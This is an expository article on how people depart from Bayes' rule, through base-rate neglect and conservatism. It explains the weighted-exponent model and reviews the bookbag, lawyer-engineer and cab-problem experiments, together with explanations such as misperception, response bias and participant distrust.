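# Base-rate neglect and conservatism: how people depart from Bayesian updating, and whether ambiguous priors explain it

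## What does Bayes' rule require, and how is a departure from it measured?

Bayes' rule is a theorem of probability that determines how much new evidence should change a belief. It combines how probable a hypothesis was beforehand with how strongly the evidence favours it. Since the 1960s psychologists, and later economists, have given people problems that the rule can solve and compared their answers with the correct one. People repeatedly depart from the rule in two ways: base-rate neglect, which is giving too little weight to how common something was to begin with, and conservatism, which is moving beliefs in the right direction but not far enough. These can look like opposite errors. Benjamin's (2018) survey of the field, *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, recounts how psychologists who had discovered base-rate neglect came to doubt the earlier work on conservatism.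 Whether the findings conflict depends on what each one measures.

### The rule, by counting

In a group of 1,000 people, 100 have a medical condition. A screening test gives the right result for 80 per cent of those with the condition and 80 per cent of those without it. One person, picked at random from the 1,000, tests positive. How likely is this person to have the condition?

Of the 100 people with the condition, 80 test positive. Of the 900 without it, 180 (20 per cent) test positive by mistake. That makes 260 positive results, 80 of them from people with the condition, so the chance of having the condition after a positive test is 80/260, or about 31 per cent. The negative results come from 20 people with the condition and 720 without it, so the chance of having it after a negative test is 20/740, or 2.7 per cent.

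The initial 10 per cent is the prior, or base rate, which is the probability of the hypothesis before the new evidence. The 31 per cent is the posterior, the probability afterwards. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. It is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A positive result has probability 0.8 for someone with the condition and 0.2 for someone without it, so the ratio is 4. More generally, a signal with accuracy α (the probability that it matches the truth) has a likelihood ratio of α/(1 − α) in favour of whatever it indicates.

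The rule is simplest in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

Here the prior odds are 100 to 900, or 1/9. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 4 gives posterior odds of 4/9, which is a probability of 4/13, the same 31 per cent. After a negative test the likelihood ratio is 1/4, so the posterior odds are 1/36 and the probability is 1/37.

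Some people answer 80 per cent. In one version of this error, which physicians also make, people confuse how often the test is positive when the disease is present with how likely the disease is when the test is positive (Shavit, 2026, *Two base rates, two weights*).

### Why this rule is the standard

The simplest reason to accept Bayes' rule is that it follows from the definition of conditional probability, as the counting shows. Someone who accepts the counts and still says 60 per cent has made a mistake about the thousand people. But the rule also applies to beliefs about single events, where nobody has a thousand cases to count, and theorists offer further arguments for using it there.

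One argument for Bayes' rule is that some people who depart from it can be exploited. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, derive the rule from a few conditions on choice. The main condition covers a person who has seen a signal but does not know which of two sources produced it. If the person would prefer bet f to bet g after learning that it was the first source, and also after learning that it was the second, then the person should prefer f before finding out. Someone who breaks this condition can start with f, pay a bookmaker a small fee to swap it for g, learn the source, and then willingly swap back. The bookmaker keeps the fee without taking any risk. But with only two hypotheses, as in the screening example, a person who discounts every signal by the same rule cannot be exploited this way, so the case for Bayes' rule cannot rest on this argument alone.

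Philosophers also defend Bayesian updating on grounds of accuracy. According to *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization* (2018), their standard argument is that, before seeing the evidence, a person should expect this way of updating to lead to the most accurate beliefs. In the screening test, suppose someone must assign the same probability to each of the 260 positive results, and we score each one by its squared distance from the truth (1 for a person with the condition, 0 for a person without). A probability of 31 per cent gives an average error of 0.21, the lowest possible, while 57 per cent gives 0.28.

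All of this assumes that the participant and the experimenter agree on the inputs, and they may not. Suppose a participant hears that the test is 80 per cent accurate but thinks there is an even chance that the result is a coin flip. For this person the accuracy is 65 per cent, the likelihood ratio falls from 4 to about 1.9, and the posterior is 17 per cent. An experimenter would record conservatism, even though the participant has applied Bayes' rule correctly to a different view of the test. Noor and Yang build their theory on this kind of distrust. The prior raises a similar difficulty. Bayes' rule needs a single prior, so a person who cannot settle on one has a set of priors and needs another rule for using it.

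### Two weights

To measure departures, most economists use a generalisation that goes back to the economist David Grether. Grether (1980), in *Bayes Rule as a Descriptive Model*, tested the psychologists' claim that people ignore base rates, and stated it as a special case of a broader model. The model puts an exponent on each part of Bayes' rule:

posterior odds = (likelihood ratio)^c × (prior odds)^d

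The signal weight c and the prior weight d both equal 1 for a Bayesian. *Coherent Distorted Beliefs* (2023) describes the model as Bayesian updating with a prior and likelihoods that are each distorted by a power function.

In the screening example, a person with c = 0.5 treats a likelihood ratio of 4 as if it were 2, and needs two independent positive tests to update as much as one test warrants. This is conservatism, which Benjamin calls underinference. With c = 2 the person treats the ratio as 16, as if one positive result were two. With c = 0 the test has no effect. The exponent d weights the prior in the same way, so d = 0.5 turns prior odds of 1/9 into 1/3, and a base rate of 10 per cent counts as 25 per cent. Any d below 1 is base-rate neglect, and at d = 0 the person starts from even odds whatever the base rate. A d above 1 makes the prior more extreme, an error the survey found so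 seldom that it has no settled name.

The weights c and d describe a pattern of answers but do not identify its cause. A person who ignores the base rate answers 80 per cent after the positive test, and so does a person who confuses the two conditional probabilities in the way Shavit describes. Both answers give c = 1 and d = 0. Benjamin therefore uses c and d only to summarise behaviour, and treats how they vary from task to task as something for a theory to explain.

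The weights also cannot capture every departure from Bayes' rule. In both Bayes' rule and the weighted rule, only the ratio of the likelihoods matters, so a symptom found in 8 per cent of the sick and 2 per cent of the healthy is as informative as one found in 80 and 20 per cent. But Noor and Yang cite experimental evidence that making a signal proportionally rarer under both hypotheses changes people's average posteriors, which no choice of c and d can reproduce. The weighted rule does have some support, however. Chan derived it in *An Axiomatic Model and Test of Belief Updating* from conditions that require, roughly, that a signal or a prior more favourable to a hypothesis should leave the posterior more favourable too, and participants in the accompanying experiment broadly complied with these conditions.

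### A wrong weight is different from too much movement

A person over-updates when they move further than a Bayesian would on the same signal, and under-updates when they move less far. These terms describe behaviour, whereas a weight is a parameter of the model. Chan, Charness and colleagues (2025), in *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating*, keep the two separate by measuring the behaviour directly. They subtract the Bayesian posterior from the reported one and set the sign so that a positive number always means too much movement in the direction of the signal. They calculate the Bayesian posterior from the prior that the participant reported, so that a misjudged prior is not counted as a mistake in updating.

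The distinction matters because a single wrong weight can produce both kinds of behaviour. The table gives the posteriors for the screening test, each calculated from the prior of 10 per cent.

| Weights | After a positive test | After a negative test |
|---|---|---|
| c = 1, d = 1 (Bayesian) | 30.8% | 2.7% |
| c = 1, d = 0.5 (base-rate neglect) | 57.1% | 7.7% |
| c = 0.5, d = 1 (conservatism) | 18.2% | 5.3% |

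In the second row, a person who neglects the base rate moves up 47 points after a positive result, where a Bayesian moves up 21. With the same weights, that person moves down 2.3 points after a negative result, where a Bayesian moves down 7.3. The posterior odds are exactly three times too high in both cases, because neglecting a low base rate always pushes the answer up. This increases the response to a positive result, which contradicts the prior that the condition is unlikely, and reduces the response to a negative result, which agrees with it. Chan and colleagues' claim that base-rate neglect results in over-updating is therefore correct only for signals that contradict the prior.

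With a weaker test, the belief can even move in the wrong direction. If the test is only 60 per cent accurate, a person with c = 1 and d = 0.5 goes from 10 per cent to 18 per cent after a negative result, despite giving the test its full weight. About 27 per cent of the updates that Chan and colleagues collected went in the wrong direction. Carelessness may well explain some of these, but a low d could explain others.

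A low c has a simpler effect. As the bottom row shows, it shortens the movement whichever way the test comes out.

### Why one answer is never enough

Suppose someone knows the prior and the accuracy of the test, sees a positive result, and says 40 per cent. The right answer is 31 per cent, so they have over-updated, but their answer alone doesn't show which weight is off. They could have weighted the evidence correctly (c = 1) and the prior too little (d = 0.82), or the prior correctly (d = 1) and the evidence too much (c = 1.29). They would also say 40 per cent if both weights were 0.5, so someone who gives the evidence half the weight it should have can still over-update.

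Gonzalez-Fernandez (2024) explains in *Belief Bias Identification* that a single reported probability gives only one equation, which is not enough to solve for two unknowns. Too little movement is similarly ambiguous because, as Shavit points out, we cannot tell from conservative answers alone whether people overweight the prior or underweight the evidence.

A second answer breaks the tie. After a negative test the person with d = 0.82 says 4.0 per cent, the person with c = 1.29 says 1.8 per cent, and the person with both weights at 0.5 says 14.3 per cent. The reason is clearest in logarithms, which turn the weighted rule into a sum:

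ln(posterior odds) = c × ln(likelihood ratio) + d × ln(prior odds)

The positive and negative tests have opposite log likelihood ratios, ln 4 and −ln 4, so adding the two equations cancels the signal term and leaves d as the only unknown. Subtracting one equation from the other cancels the prior term and leaves only c to solve for.

Some tasks can measure only one of the weights in this equation. When the prior is 50:50, the prior odds are 1, the logarithm of 1 is zero, and d drops out. Any error must then come from the signal weight, c, so these tasks are good for studying conservatism but cannot measure base-rate neglect. Many of the bookbag experiments, in which people judge which of two bags some poker chips came from, use 50:50 priors. When the evidence is equally probable under both hypotheses, c drops out and only d matters. The cab problem, a classic puzzle about a witness to a taxi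 accident, has an unequal prior and an informative witness, so c and d cannot be estimated separately from a single answer.

Early psychologists often missed this. Benjamin notes that their usual measure was the "accuracy ratio", the log of the reported posterior odds divided by the log of the correct ones. This ratio equals c when the priors are equal, but otherwise it mixes c and d and can be badly misleading. For example, the person in the second row of the table has a perfect signal weight, yet scores 0.69 after the negative test, which looks like conservatism, and −0.35 after the positive one, which has no sensible interpretation.

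### From answers to estimates

Because people's answers are noisy, researchers collect many of them across different priors and signals, and estimate c and d as the slopes in a linear regression. They usually add a constant, which measures any general leaning towards one hypothesis and should be zero for a Bayesian.

In Grether's design, as Benjamin describes it, participants saw six draws from one of two sources, whose prior probabilities varied between one third and two thirds, and said which source they thought more likely. Their answers show only which side of 50 per cent their beliefs lie on, so Grether ran a logistic regression. Its coefficients show the direction of each influence but do not translate directly into c and d. Later experimenters mostly ask participants for a probability instead.

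In a recent study by Gonzalez-Fernandez, participants watched balls drawn from an urn with an unknown share of red, and he converted their reports into the probability that at least half the balls were red. From 2,635 reports he estimated d at 0.68 and c at 2.20, which indicates both base-rate neglect and a large overreaction to the draws. But when he fitted his main model to the same experiment and allowed for other distortions, such as reading too much into a run of one colour, the group-level evidence for overreaction disappeared, while the base-rate neglect remained. A weight estimated from a short equation can therefore reflect distortions that the equation leaves out.

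In experiments where people update several times, the prior in each round is the participant's own last report. Error in that report tends to bias the estimate of d towards zero, which would look like base-rate neglect. One remedy is an instrumental variable, a quantity that affects the prior but is free of the reporting error. Chan and colleagues asked participants to judge the prior by eye from a grid of black and white squares, and used the true share of white squares as the instrument. Benjamin knew of two sequential studies that had applied such a correction, and their results barely changed.

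### Paying for accuracy

These estimates are of little use unless participants report what they believe, so economists usually pay for accuracy. A quadratic scoring rule pays a fixed sum minus an amount proportional to the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. Someone who believes the probability is p maximises average earnings by reporting p, for the same reason that 31 per cent was the best single answer for the 260 positive tests. But people who dislike risk can do better by moving their reports towards 50 per cent. A binarised version deals with this by paying in chances of winning a prize, but Chan and colleagues cite evidence that it biases reports in practice, apparently because people struggle to see that honest reporting is in their interest. They used a cruder rule that paid $3 for a report within three percentage points of the correct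 value and nothing otherwise. Gonzalez-Fernandez told participants that their best estimate would maximise their expected payoff, and offered the details to anyone who asked.

Paying participants for accuracy seems to improve the data. In later experiments, reported in *Testing Bayes rule and the representativeness heuristic*, Grether found that nonsensical or incoherent responses were three times as common when participants were not paid for accuracy, although most answered reasonably either way.

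## What did the bookbag experiments show about conservatism?

In the early 1960s, the psychologist Ward Edwards and his colleagues at the University of Michigan began comparing people's judgments with Bayes' rule, under a US Air Force contract on the design of information systems. Edwards (1965) recalls in *Human Processing of Equivocal Information* that most people at the time thought humans were good at processing information, but nobody had a formal standard to judge them by. The group's first experiment was a mock military game. Participants watched dots build up on a radar-like screen and judged which of four hypotheses was true, using a display of 48 probabilities. Their answers moved in the right direction but were far less certain than the data justified. Because the task might simply have been too complicated, the group looked for the simplest one that still required Bayes' rule.

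### Two bags of poker chips

In one version of the task from Edwards's report, the experimenter picked one of ten bookbags full of red and blue chips and told the participant how many of the ten were mostly red, how many were mostly blue, and the exact mix in each kind. The experimenter then drew 20 chips, putting each one back before drawing the next, and after every draw the participant gave a new probability for each kind of bag. Five undergraduates worked through 24 of these sequences, with bags of 70:30 or 60:40. When the correct probability was above 99.9 per cent, they tended to answer between 80 and 90 per cent. Four of the five treated the 70:30 bags as if the mix were no more lopsided than 56:44.

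Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, reported three experiments of this kind. Participants were usually conservative regardless of the prior, and their conservatism stayed about the same as they saw more chips. They came closer to Bayes' rule when each chip carried less information.

In Edwards's best-known hypothetical example, one bag holds 700 red chips and 300 blue, and the other holds 300 red and 700 blue. Someone chooses a bag at random and draws twelve chips with replacement, getting eight reds and four blues. How likely is it that this is the mostly red bag?

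A red chip is 7/3 times as probable from the mostly red bag as from the other one, and a blue chip is 3/7 times as probable, so each blue chip cancels a red one. That leaves four red chips, and a likelihood ratio of (7/3)⁴, or 29.6. The prior odds are 1, so the posterior odds are also 29.6, a probability of 97 per cent. According to Benjamin, most people say roughly 70 or 80 per cent. An answer of 70 per cent, which a single red chip would justify, corresponds to a signal weight of c = 0.25, and an answer of 80 per cent corresponds to c = 0.41.

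In *Conservatism in Human Information Processing*, Edwards (1968) similarly concluded from the early results that it takes two to five observations to change people's opinions as much as one observation should, which corresponds to a c between 0.2 and 0.5. He also stressed that the changes were orderly. They were usually proportional to what Bayes' rule prescribes, but too small.

### Fifty years of bags, pooled

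Benjamin collected the results of 16 papers in which the two bags were mirror images, like 70:30 and 30:70. To isolate c, he took the problems with equal priors and plotted the log of the reported odds against the log of the correct odds. The slope of the line, which estimates c, was 0.20 (standard error 0.06), or 0.38 (standard error 0.03) in the experiments that paid participants for accuracy.

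Neither number describes a typical problem very well. When participants had seen only one chip, c averaged 0.70, and 0.86 when they were paid. The slope across all problems is much lower because the problems with the most extreme correct answers affect it most, and people fall furthest short on those. People use most of the information in one chip but a much smaller share of the information in a large sample.

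In the pooled data, c falls by about 0.1 for every ten-percentage-point increase in signal accuracy, so people are more conservative with 80:20 bags than with 60:40 bags. It also falls with sample size. Benjamin found nine papers that varied only the number of chips, and in all nine, c was lower for larger samples. These results are hard to reconcile with the constant conservatism that Phillips and Edwards reported, and the disagreement matters for the explanations below.

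In 1972, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky demonstrated the effect of sample size. They told separate groups about two decks of cards, one with two thirds of its cards marked X and the other with one third, and varied only the sample size between groups.

| Sample | Correct probability | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 X, 2 O | 80% | 68% |
| 8 X, 4 O | 94% | 70% |
| 40 X, 20 O | 99.9999% | 70% |

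Under Bayes' rule, the answer depends on the difference between the two counts, which is 2, 4 and 20 in these samples. The participants seem to have gone by the proportion, which is always two thirds. Most experiments have found a milder version of this. Doubling a sample while keeping its proportions the same doubles the correct log odds, but Benjamin's pooled estimates imply that people's log odds rise by only about a third. Edwards's 1965 report contains an early sign of the habit: in one experiment with 60:40 bags, seven of the ten participants who answered in odds gave the ratio of red chips to blue as their answer. In the 700:300 example, that ratio would give odds of 8 to 4, or 67 per cent.

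Some people also do not respond to signals at all, which an average does not show. In several more recent experiments with individual-level data, between a third and a half of participants left their answer unchanged after a signal. If half of a group ignored the signal and half used it correctly, the average c would be 0.5, although nobody in the group gave the signal that weight. Coutts, who ran one of the experiments, concluded that non-updaters accounted for the underweighting in his data. Others dropped these observations and found that the remaining participants still moved less than a Bayesian would. Non-updating therefore explains some of the average underweighting, but probably not all of it.

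These estimates should not be applied to weak signals. Even with 60:40 bags, one chip has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Benjamin's pooled data exclude pairs of bags that are not mirror images, including the closely matched pairs he describes, such as one bag that is 60 per cent red and another that is 50 per cent red. People tend to update too much with those pairs, as they do with the most ambiguous data in Edwards's early work.

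### Three diagnoses

By the late 1960s psychologists had three main explanations for conservatism. People might misperceive how informative a sample is. They might judge each piece of evidence correctly but combine the pieces badly, which Edwards called misaggregation. Or they might reach roughly the right belief but avoid giving an extreme answer, which is a response bias.

One explanation for conservatism is **misperception**: people may misjudge how likely each bag is to produce the sample. A mostly red bag (70:30) produces exactly eight reds in twelve draws 23 per cent of the time, and a mostly blue one does so 0.8 per cent of the time. Few people realise how small the second number is. If the bags are equally likely at the start, someone who estimates the first number correctly but puts the second at 10 per cent will apply Bayes' rule correctly and still answer 70 per cent instead of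 97.

To test this idea, Peterson, DuCharme and Edwards in 1968 asked 24 undergraduates to judge which bag various samples came from, and then to estimate how often each bag would produce each possible sample. These estimates were about right for samples of three, but too evenly spread for samples of five and especially eight. When the experimenters combined the estimates using Bayes' rule, they got nearly the same answers the participants had given in their judgments about the bags, except for some very improbable samples.

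In *Subjective Sampling Distributions and Conservatism* (1968), Wheeler and Beach asked 17 participants to estimate how often two urns would produce each sample of eight. The participants then bet on which urn a given sample came from, and learned the right answer after each bet. Their estimates were too evenly spread at first, and their bets matched those estimates. After 200 bets the estimates had become too concentrated, and the next 20 bets matched them too. This shared change is better evidence of a link between estimates and bets than a single correlation would be, though both experiments were very small.

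Misperception of sampling distributions does not easily explain, however, why people are on average somewhat conservative after seeing a single chip. A person who hears that 70 per cent of the chips are red presumably believes that the next chip will be red with probability 70 per cent, so there is no sampling distribution to get wrong.

Edwards thought misaggregation was probably the major cause of conservatism. The main evidence came from experiments in which participants supplied the likelihoods themselves. In one, they estimated how probable various reconnaissance reports would be if, say, war were impending, and then revised their beliefs as reports came in. Their beliefs still changed less than their own estimates implied. Edwards therefore proposed a system in which people would judge how well each item of evidence fitted each hypothesis, and a computer would do the multiplying.

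Benjamin is more cautious about this evidence. The participants may have been unsure of their estimates or stated them inaccurately, and in either case applying Bayes' rule to their numbers alone gives the wrong standard. The experimenters also assumed that the reports were independent, usually without checking whether the participants thought so. If two reports might come from the same patrol, the second should count for less.

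Misaggregation, at least as Edwards described it, also doesn't easily explain conservatism after a single chip. A weight below 1 fits the answers, but with a 50:50 prior there is nothing to combine the chip with. If people have difficulty combining evidence, they should become more conservative as it accumulates, which most experiments find, but there is little reason to expect conservatism after the first chip.

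*A Response Bias Explanation of Conservative Human Inference* (Du Charme, 1969) attributes conservatism to response bias. In experiments that Benjamin reviews, Du Charme drew signals from normal distributions and had participants update after each one. Their answers were almost exactly right when the correct log odds lay between −1 and +1, but not extreme enough outside that range. The pattern was the same after a single signal. Neither misperception nor a constant underweighting of evidence predicts this pattern.

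If the difficulty lies in giving the answer, changing the response scale should reduce conservatism. A probability cannot exceed 100 per cent, so a person already at 90 has little room left, whereas odds have no ceiling. In the 1965 report, Swain and Edwards had three groups of five students judge the same sequences from 70:30 bags. One group divided 100 washers between two pegs to show probabilities, another stated odds aloud, and the third set a pointer on a logarithmic scale of odds. The average c was about 0.22 with washers, 0.31 with spoken odds and 0.35 with the pointer. The scale made some difference, but most of the conservatism remained. The differences between people were larger than those between scales, with individual weights ranging from 0.15 to 0.76.

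Paying participants had more puzzling effects. Phillips, in work described in the same report, paid three groups under different rules. The groups paid under a logarithmic rule and a linear rule did better than an unpaid group. But the linear rule pays in proportion to the probability given to the correct bag, which rewards exaggeration. Someone who is 70 per cent sure earns 0.58 of the prize on average by saying so, and 0.70 by claiming certainty. The linear group may have improved because the rule encouraged more extreme answers, not because their beliefs were more accurate. The group paid under a quadratic rule, which rewards honesty, was less accurate than the unpaid group, and Edwards had no explanation for that.

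Feedback can have a similar effect. Donnell and DuCharme told participants the correct probability after each of 60 problems, and the participants' conservatism disappeared, mostly within the first ten. But when they moved on to a new kind of problem that untrained people tend to get right, they overshot, apparently because they had learned to give bigger numbers.

Response bias cannot fully explain conservatism either. The best evidence comes from problems that share a correct answer. Griffin and Tversky (1992) gave people samples from 60:40 bags, with reds making up 3 of 3, 4 of 5, 6 of 9 and 10 of 17 draws. Reds lead by three in every sample, so the correct probability that the bag is mostly red is always 77 per cent. The median answers were less extreme for the larger samples, but they would have been the same for every sample if people had only toned down extreme beliefs when reporting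 them.

Researchers who tried to settle the matter with a single experiment reached different conclusions. In *Misaggregation Explains Conservative Inference About Normally Distributed Populations*, Wheeler and Edwards tested all three hypotheses with the kind of stimuli Du Charme had used, but they favored misaggregation instead. Benjamin sees evidence for each hypothesis and thinks experiments to separate them should still be a priority. That seems right. Misperception and the habit of going by proportions best fit the effect of sample size, while response bias probably accounts for part of the shortfall when the correct answer is close to certainty.

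### Perhaps people do not believe the experimenter

All three diagnoses assume that the participant has made a mistake. But someone who doubts the evidence, like the participant who distrusted the screening test, is right to revise their opinion less. Edwards had already reported that participants behaved as though they did not believe what the experimenter told them about the bags. Winkler and Murphy (1973), in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results*, suggested that people bring habits from ordinary life into the laboratory. In ordinary life, successive reports often repeat one another, sources make mistakes, and the situation changes while we are learning about it. These are good reasons for caution, but none of them applies to chips drawn at random from a bag. *The importance of being conservative* proves that a Bayesian who wrongly treats data as independent will probably end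 up with odds that are too extreme, and makes a similar case about data that may be unreliable.

Corner, Harris and Hahn (2010), in *Conservatism in Belief Revision and Participant Skepticism*, based a model of the bookbag task on participants' distrust. They pointed out that experimenters often did not draw at random and could find a chip of the colour they wanted by touch. The 1965 report supports this. For the comparison of response scales, the experimenters drew the sequences in advance, kept the ones that looked representative of the bag, and presented the chips as if drawing them on the spot.

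In the model, the participant treats each chip as a report from a witness who is correct with probability r. If the bag is mostly red with accuracy α, the probability of seeing a red chip is then

αr + (1 − α)(1 − r)

Corner and colleagues set r, the probability that a reported colour is correct, at 0.6. The probability of a red report is then 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54 for a bag with a 70:30 mix of red and blue chips, and 0.46 for the opposite bag. This lowers the likelihood ratio of one red chip from 2.33 to 1.17, which is equivalent to c = 0.19. After eight reds and four blues, someone who updated this way would give the mostly red bag a probability of 66 per cent, close to the usual answer.

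So distrust can produce conservatism of about the right size. Corner and colleagues also claim that their model reproduces the finer pattern in Phillips and Edwards: conservatism is greater for 70:30 bags than for 60:40 bags, and constant as chips accumulate. On the first point the model gets the direction right, but the difference is tiny, since c is 0.19 for the 70:30 bags and 0.20 for the 60:40 bags. In the experiment with five undergraduates, participants moved about as far on a chip from either kind of bag. As a chip from a 70:30 bag is worth about twice as much in log odds, their c must have been about twice as large for the 60:40 bags. (They saw the two kinds in mixed order, though, and may have confused them.)

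The constant c is a bigger problem, because if people discount every chip separately and by the same amount, c should not depend on the sample size, but in most experiments it does. The model also cannot explain Griffin and Tversky's result, because it gives a lead of three reds the same weight whether it comes from three chips or seventeen. A participant who suspected that the whole sequence was staged might well discount large samples more. Corner and colleagues considered the fact that all the draws come from one source, but argued that participants cannot know how the experimenter might be cheating, and so can only treat each draw as a little unreliable.

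There is little direct evidence for the distrust explanation. Corner and colleagues ran a simulation but no new experiment. They cite work in which people who had taken part in earlier experiments, or had been deceived in them, behaved more warily. They also cite a study of a different judgment task, in which a model that allowed for disbelief fitted people's answers well. Winkler and Murphy report that participants were often less conservative, or not conservative at all, when experimenters made the task more like real life, for example by using unreliable or redundant sources. This fits their view that people apply everyday caution to tasks that don't call for it, but most of those experiments still used variations of the bag-and-chip task.

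Participants may also distrust the stated base rate, which can make them look conservative when they are not, as Howe, Perfors and colleagues (2022) note in *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning*. In their first experiment, they stated no base rate and asked 107 people to draw their own prior as a histogram before seeing five chips. People were still moderately conservative when measured against their own priors. This design rules out distrust of a stated base rate, but participants may still have distrusted the chips, which the experimenters had fixed at four red and one blue.

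The obvious test is to let participants draw the chips themselves, which Corner and colleagues proposed but left for future work. They noted that this change had reduced base-rate neglect in an earlier experiment. In dozens of other experiments, someone draws chips or balls in front of the participants, and conservatism is still the usual finding. Grether chose the task for his economics experiments partly because it made the random process transparent. However, participants can watch a draw without trusting it, as the staged draws of 1965 show.

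The single-chip results give a rough limit on what distrust can explain. If people discount each chip as unreliable, they should discount the first as much as the twentieth. When people are paid for accuracy, c after one chip averages 0.86, although this rests on only seven problems. Discounting of that size would lower the correct 97 per cent in Edwards's example to about 95 per cent, still far above 70.

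## What did the cab problem and its relatives show about base-rate neglect?

Most of the bookbag experiments gave the two bags equal priors, so they could not show whether people use base rates. Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, made the priors unequal and replaced the chips with short descriptions of people. Edwards's participants had revised their beliefs too little when given good evidence. Kahneman and Tversky's results looked like the reverse, because their participants let these descriptions outweigh almost everything they knew beforehand.

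### Lawyers and engineers

Kahneman and Tversky told 85 participants that psychologists had interviewed 30 engineers and 70 lawyers and written a short description of each. They told another 86 that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups then read the same five descriptions, supposedly drawn at random from the 100, and estimated the probability that each person was an engineer. One description was of Jack, a careful, conservative father of four who has no interest in politics and spends his free time on carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

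The design works even though nobody knows how strongly a taste for mathematical puzzles points to engineering. A description's likelihood ratio should be the same in both groups, so it cancels when we divide the 70-engineer group's posterior odds by the 30-engineer group's. This leaves the ratio of the prior odds, 70/30 divided by 30/70, which is 5.44. If the group told there were 30 engineers gives Jack a 50 per cent chance of being one, the group told there were 70 should give him an 84 per cent chance.

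The average answers were 50 and 55 per cent. Under the weighted rule, the two groups' odds should differ by a factor of 5.44^d, whatever the signal weight. They differed by a factor of about 1.2, which gives a prior weight of d = 0.12. This estimate is rough because it comes from averages across people and descriptions. The five-point gap was statistically significant, so the base rate had an effect, but a very small one.

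Participants used the base rate when they had no other information. Asked for the probability that a man picked at random was an engineer, with no description of him, the two groups gave median answers of exactly 30 and 70 per cent. But they ignored the base rate when given an uninformative description. Another of the five descriptions was of Dick, a married 30-year-old of high ability who is popular with his colleagues. Kahneman and Tversky wrote it to give no clue to his profession, and both groups put the probability that he was an engineer at 50 per cent.

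The finding about Dick has not held up in every study. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *Evidential Impact of Base Rates*, acknowledge that other researchers found people relying entirely on the base rate under apparently similar conditions. In most studies, the uninformative description made people rely less on the base rate but not ignore it.

In another of the 1973 experiments, 114 psychology graduate students read a sketch of Tom W., an orderly, unsociable student with a taste for science fiction, and ranked nine fields by how likely he was to be studying them. More than 95 per cent ranked computer science above humanities and education, although a separate group estimated that humanities and education had about three times as many students. The rankings almost perfectly matched a third group's judgments of how similar Tom was to the typical student in each field (correlation 0.97). The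 graduate students relied on the sketch even though it supposedly came from projective personality tests, which they thought would identify a student's field only 23 per cent of the time. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people judge by representativeness, meaning how well a case fits their image of a category.

### The cab problem

Representativeness has less to offer when a problem contains no stereotypes, as in this one:

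In a city with two cab companies, 85 per cent of the cabs are Blue and 15 per cent are Green. One night a cab hits someone and drives off, and a witness identifies it as Green. A court tests the witness under similar conditions and finds that they name each colour correctly 80 per cent of the time. How likely is it that the cab was Green?

The prior odds are 15/85, or 3/17, and the likelihood ratio is 4, so the posterior odds are 12/17 and the probability is 12/29, about 41 per cent. Counting gives the same result. Shown 100 cabs in the city's proportions, the witness would call 12 of the 15 Green cabs and 17 of the 85 Blue cabs Green, so only 12 of the 29 "Green" reports would be correct.

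The usual answer to the cab problem is 80 per cent. Bar-Hillel (1977), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, found that 36 per cent of participants gave this answer, which was also the median, and only about one in ten gave an answer close to the Bayesian one of 41 per cent. Tversky and Kahneman describe a similar error in a study at Harvard Medical School. It asked 60 students and physicians how likely a person who tests positive is to have a disease that affects one person in 1,000, if the test has a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. Almost half said 95 per cent. The right answer, assuming the test catches every case, is about 2 per cent, and 11 of the 60 gave it.

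Many combinations of c and d would produce an answer of 80 per cent, but variants of the problem narrow them down. Bar-Hillel reports that experimenters changed the share of cabs to 60:40 and 50:50, changed the witness's accuracy to 60 and 50 per cent, gave the witness's report before the base rate, and had the witness name the more common colour. In every variant, the typical answer followed the witness's accuracy regardless of the share of cabs, which is the pattern that c = 1 and d = 0 would produce.

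Bar-Hillel also concluded that conservatism was an artifact of the bag experiments. She argued that an experimenter can make people revise too much or too little by choosing how strong the evidence is relative to the base rate. The argument is sound for tasks with unequal priors, where neglect alone can produce both errors. But it cannot explain conservatism in experiments with equal priors, which have no base rate to neglect.

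### Do base rates seem irrelevant?

Bar-Hillel tried about 45 problems on some 1,500 people, mostly applicants taking the entrance exam of the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, who had good reason to concentrate. To test whether people are unable to combine two uncertain pieces of information, she added a second witness to the cab problem, who was right 70 per cent of the time and said the cab was Blue. Of 27 participants, 14 put the chance that the cab was Green at 55 per cent, halfway between the 80 per cent implied by the first witness and the 30 per cent implied by the second. When both witnesses said Green, 24 of 29 participants answered 75 per cent.

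So people do combine evidence, but by averaging it. This is also a mistake, because a second reliable witness who agrees with the first should raise the probability, yet the usual answer fell from 80 to 75 per cent. Nearly everyone used both witnesses' reports but ignored the base rate of cab colours. With the base rate included, the correct answers are 23 per cent when the witnesses disagree and 62 per cent when they agree.

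Bar-Hillel argues that people leave base rates out because they think they should. In her account, people rank information by how relevant it seems, let the more relevant item dominate, and combine items only when they seem equally relevant. In an earlier experiment she cites, people chose between arguments about which information mattered in the cab problem. Half chose the argument that only the witness mattered, even though the list included a correct argument for using both the witness and the base rate.

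According to Bar-Hillel (1980), the journal version of the report, information seems more relevant the more specifically it bears on the case. A witness's account of this particular cab is more specific than a statistic about all the cabs in the city. But a statistic can also become specific if people read it as a cause. Tversky and Kahneman tested this with a version in which the two companies were the same size but Blue cabs accounted for 85 per cent of cab accidents. The arithmetic is unchanged, but the number now suggests that Blue drivers are reckless. The median answer dropped from 80 to 60 per cent.

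They also describe an experiment by Icek Ajzen in which people judged the probability that a student had passed an exam. In one version, people learned either that 75 per cent of the class had passed or that 75 per cent had failed, which suggests an easy or a hard exam. This base rate changed their judgments by 34 percentage points. In the other, people learned that a researcher had deliberately picked a sample in which 75 per cent had passed or failed, and the base rate changed their judgments by 12 points.

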